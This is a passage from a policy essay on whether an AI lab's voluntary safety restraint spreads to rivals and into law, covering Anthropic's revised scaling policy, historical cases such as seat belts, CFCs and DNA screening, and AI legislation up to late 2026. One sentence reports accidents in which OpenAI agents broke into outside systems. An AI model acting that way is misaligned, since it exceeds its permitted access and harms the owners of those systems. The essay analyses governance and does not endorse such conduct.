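A lab's promise to match its rivals' level of care should help in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to be careful if the others are. A rival that believes the promise can take precautions without worrying about falling behind. If it cuts corners, it loses the benefit of the first lab's restraint. An unconditional promise to pause gives rivals no such reason to be careful, because they benefit from the pause however they behave.

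But the outcome can depend on where the labs start. If two labs both follow Anthropic's rule from 2024, each starts with strong safeguards and may lower them only if the other falls short, so both can keep strong safeguards indefinitely. If both follow the new appendix instead, each starts with weaker safeguards and waits for strong evidence that the other has better ones before improving its own, so both can keep their promises indefinitely without improving their safeguards.

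Under the older rule, though, a single careless newcomer could release both labs from their obligations, and both might then drop their safeguards together. A newcomer like this could undo less under the new rule, because the labs have promised less. The choice between the rules depends on whether the field is more likely to start out careful and slip, or to have somebody take the first step.

As a first step, Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrating its own safety in ways that others can check, and it hopes competitors will do the same. The promise to adopt cheap improvements doesn't require every rival to cooperate, so it can spread good ideas even if several labs are careless, though only ideas that are cheap to adopt. Williams and Freund consider the promise a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it.

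Karnofsky sees the appendix mainly as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions, and thinks that as written it can't do much good or much harm. He doubts that a firmer promise would get rivals to hold back, because he believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, no promise to match their restraint will change those companies' behaviour, and there will always be a careless holdout.

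### The dispute over version 3

Critics and defenders of the change agree more than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody, even among those who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should keep its old commitment purely because it promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still insist that Anthropic broke a promise and should be held to account.

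Their evidence is mostly what Anthropic's staff told people. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

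Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines stood and never claimed they wouldn't move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Thomas supports the new policy, so his admission is better evidence than its opponents' recollections.

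It also matters who relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary rules because he understood the aim was to show that such commitments worked, so that governments could turn them into law.

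Williams and Freund were dismayed at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they see a loss too, because a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect.

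Losing the fixed thresholds may also make it easier to miss a gradual rise in danger. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which no single moment sets off an alarm. Conditional promises are particularly vulnerable to this, because each step can look small next to what a competitor has just done.

If Anthropic has a clear lead and a highly capable model, it still promises to delay, regardless of what others have committed to. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed to hold back. He is right about less capable models, for which the appendix requires no delay. More broadly, he trusts Anthropic's commitments less after seeing one dropped, and he argues that people should describe the new ones as intentions.

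This is a serious problem for promises that are supposed to influence rivals. With Grace's invented payoffs, a lab would hold back only if it were more than 80% sure that its competitor would too. A competitor that has watched Anthropic drop a demanding promise before having to keep it has good reason to be less sure than that. Anthropic's board can also change the policy again, after consulting the Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down because of the appendix might get no advance warning.

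Anthropic could rebuild some of that trust by keeping a promise when doing so hurts the company. Mowshowitz credited it with announcing the change early instead of slipping it in just before a release, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week delay in November is probably too short to meet his test, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it was announced. Williams and Freund suggest cheaper ways to make the promises firmer, such as a minimum number of staff for the company's safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Both would still bind Anthropic if a rival acted carelessly.

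## How one firm's practice becomes a standard or a law

With a conditional promise, a lab offers its rivals something in return for being careful. Restraint can also spread without any offer, when recruits and customers come to expect it or a government makes it compulsory. If it spreads, it can reduce danger far more than one lab's restraint alone. Suppose a lab has 20% of a market in which every unit sold is equally dangerous. It adds a precaution that halves the danger of its own product, but loses a fifth of its sales to rivals. The total danger falls by 8%. If the rivals then adopt the precaution too, the total reduction rises to 50%.

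### How a practice spreads

The process usually starts when one firm shows that a precaution works and that the firm can take it and stay in business. Rivals can then no longer claim that it's impossible. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the stricter safeguards it had introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies had added similar filters against biological weapons.

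People and companies that the rivals depend on may then ask them for the same precaution. A recruit can turn down a job at a firm that doesn't take it, and a customer can require it in a contract. Insurers can charge careful firms less, as American fire insurers did in the nineteenth century for mills that installed sprinklers. An industry body may also write the practice down, so that buyers can ask for it by name and newcomers don't have to work it out themselves.

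A law binds firms that don't care about their reputation. It also helps those that were already careful, because their rivals now bear the same burden. Many practices stall before becoming law. Firms also sometimes adopt a practice because they expect a law, so it is misleading to say that the law copied them.

### What recruits tell Anthropic's rivals

Anthropic's race to the top depends heavily on recruits. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He says a few such messages nearly always make a rival far more interested in that practice. He thinks people underestimate the effect because it is decentralised and mostly implicit.

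Amodei described another route in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). When Anthropic published its safety framework, he said, people inside other companies pushed harder for something similar. He added that it doesn't matter which company wins or which one started the race to the top, as long as they all copy one another's good practices.

Amodei names no candidate, practice or rival in his story about recruits, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei also asks only people who chose Anthropic. A rival learns why it lost them, but it also knows how many others accepted its offers without mentioning the practice.

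Copying a practice makes business sense for a rival if the recruits it would gain are worth more than the practice costs. That may well be true of publishing a policy, but it is much less likely with delaying a model for several months. So even if Amodei's account is accurate, competition for recruits probably spreads cheap practices better than expensive ones.

His view has some independent support. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often a candidate's refusal has changed a rival's policy.

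Stelling and colleagues, working for SaferAI, also report evidence against a strong version of the claim. Since 2023, Anthropic's framework has provided for an executive who oversees compliance. Appointing one is cheap, and outsiders can easily notice it. Yet in late 2025, Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies whose framework described such a role in detail. Three others mentioned something similar, and eight didn't mention one at all.

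### Four cases from other industries

People who hope one firm's restraint will spread often point to examples from older industries. These examples differ a good deal in who moved first and why.

| Practice | The firm's move | First binding rule for the industry | Would a rule benefit the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | Volvo fits it from 1959 | American federal standard, 1968 | Probably, since its cars already had the belts |
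| Package of car safety features | Ford sells it from autumn 1955 | American federal standards, 1968 | Perhaps, but the industry resisted regulation |
| Ending the use of CFCs | DuPont backs limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 | Yes, it could sell substitutes |
| Screening orders for DNA | Five suppliers agree on a protocol in 2009 | None in the United States by the end of 2025 | Yes, since firms that don't screen have lower costs |

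### Volvo's seat belt and Ford's safety package

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point seat belt, which crosses both the lap and the chest, to the front seats of cars sold in the Nordic countries. Nils Bohlin, a safety engineer at Volvo, had designed the belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without charge.

Volvo was well ahead of the law, but others had worked on seat belts before it. Two Americans had already patented a three-point belt, and engineers at Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, had been working on belts after a series of road accidents among its staff. Volvo's version was better and easy to fasten with one hand. In 1967 Volvo published a study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden, in which no belted occupant had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

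American federal rules required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, nearly nine years after Volvo introduced them. Volvo gave up licence fees but gained a reputation for safety that it still uses in its advertising. The belts at first saved fewer lives than they could have, because most people didn't wear them until state laws required it. Only about 14% of Americans buckled up in 1984, when New York passed the first of those laws.

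Ford had tried to sell safety four years before Volvo's belt. Its 1956 models came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries, and buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Ford was acting on crash research it had helped to fund at Cornell University.

Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford soon toned down its safety advertising. The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The evidence was poor, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, when Ford wasn't advertising safety. But the belief stopped other manufacturers from following Ford.

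Lap belts became standard after Wisconsin and other states began to require them in the early 1960s. In 1964 Congress told the federal government to set safety requirements for the cars it bought, and manufacturers added many of the required features to the cars they sold to the public. A 1966 law led to national standards for all cars. That law owed far more to Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and to the discovery that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, than to Ford's example. Manufacturers resisted it at first. Ford had shown that the features were feasible, but that achieved little until governments required them, by law or as a condition of buying cars.

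### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

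In 1975 the household-products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. It had other propellants available, and worried customers were already turning away from aerosols. The US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont began looking for substitutes for the remaining uses, but cut the research back around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

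In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont endorsed international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel had linked CFCs to measured ozone losses, the company announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

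DuPont therefore acted only after both the science and the treaty, although its support helped make a stricter treaty possible. It also had commercial reasons to support international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. A limit that applied only in the United States would have shifted business to European producers, whereas an international one restricted them too. A lab that slows down has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, unless customers will pay more for a safer model.

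### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The danger became obvious in 2002, when American scientists announced that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA bought by mail. In 2006 a British newspaper obtained a short piece of smallpox DNA the same way.

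Some suppliers were already screening by then. In November 2009 five suppliers, which together had about 80% of the world's capacity, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common protocol. American officials released draft guidance that month and a final version in 2010. The firms moved early, but they had followed the scientists and could see that the government was about to act.

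More than a decade later, screening in the United States was still voluntary. In 2024 the White House introduced a rule that researchers receiving federal money should buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Suppliers that screen pay for software and for experts to examine suspicious orders, so competitors that don't screen can charge less. The suppliers that screen would therefore gain from a rule that applied to everyone.

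Most of the market had adopted the practice, but it didn't always work. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Determined buyers will look for the supplier with the weakest checks, just as they would look for the AI company with the weakest filters, so voluntary adoption by 80% of a market may provide much less than 80% of the protection that full adoption would.

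### Where safety frameworks came from

Safety frameworks have gone further than DNA screening, moving from one company's policy to a law in about two years. Anthropic's first framework took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version three months later, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

Amodei tends to simplify this history. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months, though he acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows them. In the 2024 podcast he had said, more accurately, that some companies still had nothing similar.

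METR, then called ARC Evals, had also been discussing the idea with several organisations. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what such a policy should contain, and credited much of the thinking to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A developer would specify which dangerous capabilities its current protections couldn't handle, test for them, and pause if it couldn't improve the protections in time. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but hoped they would give companies and regulators practice and produce experienced people whom regulators could hire.

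Politicians were interested from the start. METR noted that a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in public. Before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies, and OpenAI announced it was working on one. OpenAI might have published something similar that winter even if Anthropic had not gone first.

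Anthropic's example and the government's request came so close together that their effects can't be separated by date. The next wave of frameworks is easier to explain. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. Most of the companies had known of Anthropic's example for more than a year but acted only when a government deadline arrived.

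*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French company Mistral AI among the others. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

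### Copying the form more than the substance

The existence of a framework is a poor guide to how much it restrains a company. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion. If a race to the top is working well, this gap should close as companies copy one another's strongest rules. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. That is odd, since governance can borrow more from older industries than AI risk analysis can. They assessed only what companies had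 written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much the promises differ. Nine of the twelve policies have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Microsoft promises to pause both if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. xAI's criteria for releasing a model include a dishonesty rate below 50% on a particular benchmark.

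Companies may also follow when another firm weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own policies, without adopting risk reports like the ones Anthropic has added. If many firms modeled their policies on Anthropic's, its later changes should influence them too.

### What governments turned into rules

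Governments have adopted parts of these frameworks in three main documents. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the promises companies made in Seoul, which nobody can enforce. Each company promised to assess its models' risks, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

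The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025. The AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the Code is one way for them to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, report serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it (California Legislature, 2025). New York has passed a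 similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary to sign, but backed by the AI Act | Binding |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The company, with outside advice | The company, using measurable levels of risk | The company |
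| Must a company stop if the risk is too high? | It promises to | Yes, if it has signed | Not unless its own framework requires it |

The duty to publish a framework and follow it therefore became law in California, but a general duty to pause did not. A developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to reach any particular decision. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

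SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise to pause enforceable, because a company that writes one into its framework has to keep it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and justify the change. Anthropic's framework for the law is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is writing one policy for the law and another "for real".

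The fine is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For companies of this size, the embarrassment of breaking the law probably matters more than the fine.

The EU Code comes closer to a duty to pause. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must reduce them before going ahead. The company sets its own criteria, but they must include at least one level of risk that the model hasn't reached. A company that doesn't sign isn't bound by these terms, though the AI Act still requires it to reduce serious risks.

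Anthropic counts the laws in California, New York and Europe as successes for its policy. It deserves some of the credit, because legislators could point to a working example and ask other companies for the same. METR's design and the Seoul deadline probably contributed as much. There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic influenced what frameworks contain than that it influenced whether governments acted.

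### When restraint has spread

In all these cases, the practice spread furthest where it placed little burden on the firms that had to adopt it. A seat belt adds little to the price of a car, and a framework takes up some of an AI company's staff time and some of its freedom. CFCs were harder to give up, but DuPont had substitutes to sell. No lab has yet shown that it can afford a long pause, so legislators who want to require one have no successful example to cite.

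It also helped if outsiders could check the practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had done most to keep their earlier voluntary commitments on identifying AI-generated content and least to keep those on protecting their models from theft. Recruits and customers can't inspect a lab's security the way they can look for a watermark.

Clear evidence of danger mattered as well. Measurements of ozone over Antarctica did more to end the use of CFCs than any company's example. Anthropic had hoped its capability thresholds would likewise alert other companies and governments when a model became dangerous. It admits that this mostly failed. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took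 so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

Finally, governments had a large part in nearly every success, as legislators, customers or hosts of a summit with a deadline. After the large technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police, only city and state bans limited the specialist vendors. Amodei doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough. In the podcast he argued that companies can't be trusted to keep voluntary plans on their own, and that for some dangers it makes no difference if three out of five companies are safe and the other two aren't.

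These cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember the practices that spread and forget the ones that didn't. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco in 2014, giving up about $2 billion of sales a year, but its main rival, Walgreens, kept selling cigarettes. Suppose a hundred firms each adopt a costly precaution and ten of the precautions spread. If people remember eight of the ten successes and three of the ninety failures, almost three-quarters of the cases they remember will be successes, even though only one attempt in ten worked.

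## Using a place at the frontier to influence legislation

A law that binds every lab would remove most of the replacement problem, because no rival could legally supply what a careful lab withholds. In the earlier example, a precaution reduced the total danger by 8% when one lab took it alone and by 50% when all of them did. Raising the chance of a law requiring the precaution by 19 percentage points would do as much good as the lab taking the precaution alone.

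Amodei counts advocacy for such laws among the ways Anthropic is supposed to make the whole industry safer. A lab at the frontier can influence legislators in three ways. It can offer evidence from models that nobody else can test yet, show that a rule is practical because it already follows it, and use the money and access of a large company. Only the second comes directly from restraint, since a reckless lab can also have evidence and money.

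### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have made them liable for some harms. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

California legislators accepted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 and rejected many others, as the company told Governor Gavin Newsom in an August letter (Anthropic, 2024). The amended bill no longer created a new regulator, and it gave the state less power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It also thought companies like itself could feasibly manage the burden of complying.

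Other companies were less favourable. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems in the amended bill. The legislature passed the bill overwhelmingly, but Newsom vetoed it.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argues that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's letter had praised this narrow coverage because it spared smaller companies, so the letter's assurance that the bill was affordable didn't answer the objection. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Governor Newsom also worried about burdening California's leading AI companies, a concern Anthropic had addressed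 directly but without success.

Anthropic therefore changed the text of SB 1047, but the bill was still vetoed. The changes weakened the bill, though they may also have improved it if Anthropic was right that rigid rules would soon be out of date. SB 53, which became law the following year, kept the duty to publish a safety framework, one of the main benefits Anthropic had seen in SB 1047.

### The fight over barring state laws

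Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the largest AI companies had mostly stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. Soon afterwards, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

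The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. One company's opposition is unlikely to have decided a vote with that large a margin, and state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban. But Amodei's article showed that the industry was divided, which may have made it easier for some senators to vote against the ban.

Supporters soon tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed this, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The article also describes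 a new bipartisan draft under which states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months.

During this fight, Trump's White House AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. That seems right, because Anthropic was issuing such warnings long before they were useful in Washington. But a sincere company can still ask for rules that suit it, so the rules need separate scrutiny.

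### Evidence from Mythos and from accidents

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test them, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. He thought policymakers were becoming more willing to act, and that Mythos had proved AI was now strategically important. By then, Trump had signed an executive order that moved towards a larger role for government.

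Mythos is probably the best example of a lab influencing policy through technical evidence. Anthropic discovered what the model could do before anyone outside the company, and AISI could then test it independently. Withholding the model may also have made Anthropic's warning more believable than a marketing claim, because it meant giving up revenue. But OpenAI was close behind, so governments would soon have had similar evidence without Anthropic.

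On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, after accidents in which some of its own agents broke into outside systems (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Lehane (2026) announced the change in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, citing the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model and the growing role of AI in research. OpenAI seems to have changed its position mainly because of its own models' abilities and behaviour, and Lehane doesn't credit Anthropic's example.

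The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. Newsom signed two of them that day, so the endorsement can have had little effect on those two. Lehane admits that OpenAI hadn't supported some of the bills before. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that one of the signed laws sets up a way to approve independent assessors but doesn't require developers to use them. The other requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

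Both companies also say they supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass them, but there is no public evidence that any of the three would have failed without either company's support. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching rules that become the basis of a national standard. If that works, OpenAI's influence will mostly be on which rules the states copy.

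OpenAI's plan for federal law is softer than its call for mandatory rules suggests. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the center couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by its deadline. It also found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the risks.

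### Three proposals from Anthropic in six months

Anthropic published its own framework for a federal law alongside Amodei's June essay. In October Politico revealed that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill, and on 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. The three differ considerably:

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
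|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could stop a model | It poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | It poses unacceptable risks, or doesn't meet safety standards for its level of capability |
| Who would decide | The government, using outside assessments | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The responsible authority, under clear procedures |
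| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |

The October draft was much weaker than the June framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft's threshold resembles one in California's laws. But California's SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which dangers a company has to plan for, while the draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene. The draft would also require the danger to be imminent, which is hard to show for an unreleased model.

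The draft also barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that provision. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company spokesperson maintained that the draft represented the June proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

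The November principles go further than either of the earlier texts. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block their training, internal use or release.
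3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities.

Amodei presents Anthropic's own conduct as an example of these principles, but its voluntary wait is 14 days, a sixth to a quarter of what he wants the law to require. By the same rough calculation as before, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set a lab back by 24 to 36 days if it had no help from AI during that time, and by less if it could keep using its previous model. Every lab under the law would face a similar delay, so none of them would fall behind the others.

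Blocking a release could cost far more. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that labs recover a significant part of a model's training costs in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay reduces what they recover. Anthropic could afford to hold back Mythos, but a poorer lab might not survive a similar delay.

### Whether the rules would suit Anthropic

Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Start-ups would be exempt until they grew past those thresholds, so the framework doesn't fit very well with critics' frequent suspicion that large companies want regulation their smaller competitors can't afford.

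A more serious worry is that established labs will get weak rules that protect all of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who fear that even the November principles would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to test reliably for a model's future dangers. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the tests and risk reports would effectively constrain companies. Amodei partly answers this worry by insisting that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the regulations, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe is of limited use.

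Bullock liked the November essay but no longer trusted the company behind it. He said that Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", the October draft, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He overlooked Amodei's support for bills to restrict chip exports, but those limit Chinese labs, and Bullock has a strong point about laws that would restrain Anthropic itself. He proposed that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which is a fair test.

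Amodei now wants the authorities to be able to stop training when safeguards fall short, which is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. Dropping it makes Anthropic a less credible advocate for such a rule, but it also supports the case for one, because it shows how easily a lab can abandon a voluntary limit. The October draft is harder to excuse, because it contradicted a position on state laws that Anthropic had taken only four months earlier, and no competitor forced the company to write it.

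### Money on both sides

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also funded election campaigning through Public First, a network that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February, and had provided half of the $80 million the group had raised by the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

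The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns a large stake in OpenAI. Both labs say the networks are independent of them (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting his run for Congress and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing it, but he lost his primary in June.

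In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its candidates also disagree with its agenda. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

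Voters' own opinions probably mattered more. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in the general election. Public First can still point to some gains, since it supported Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and both will enter Congress.

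Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one, because a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a strict law would still need his agreement or many Republican votes. A careful lab's influence may therefore achieve more in the states than in Washington for now, which makes the October draft's attack on state rules more damaging.

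### People outside the labs

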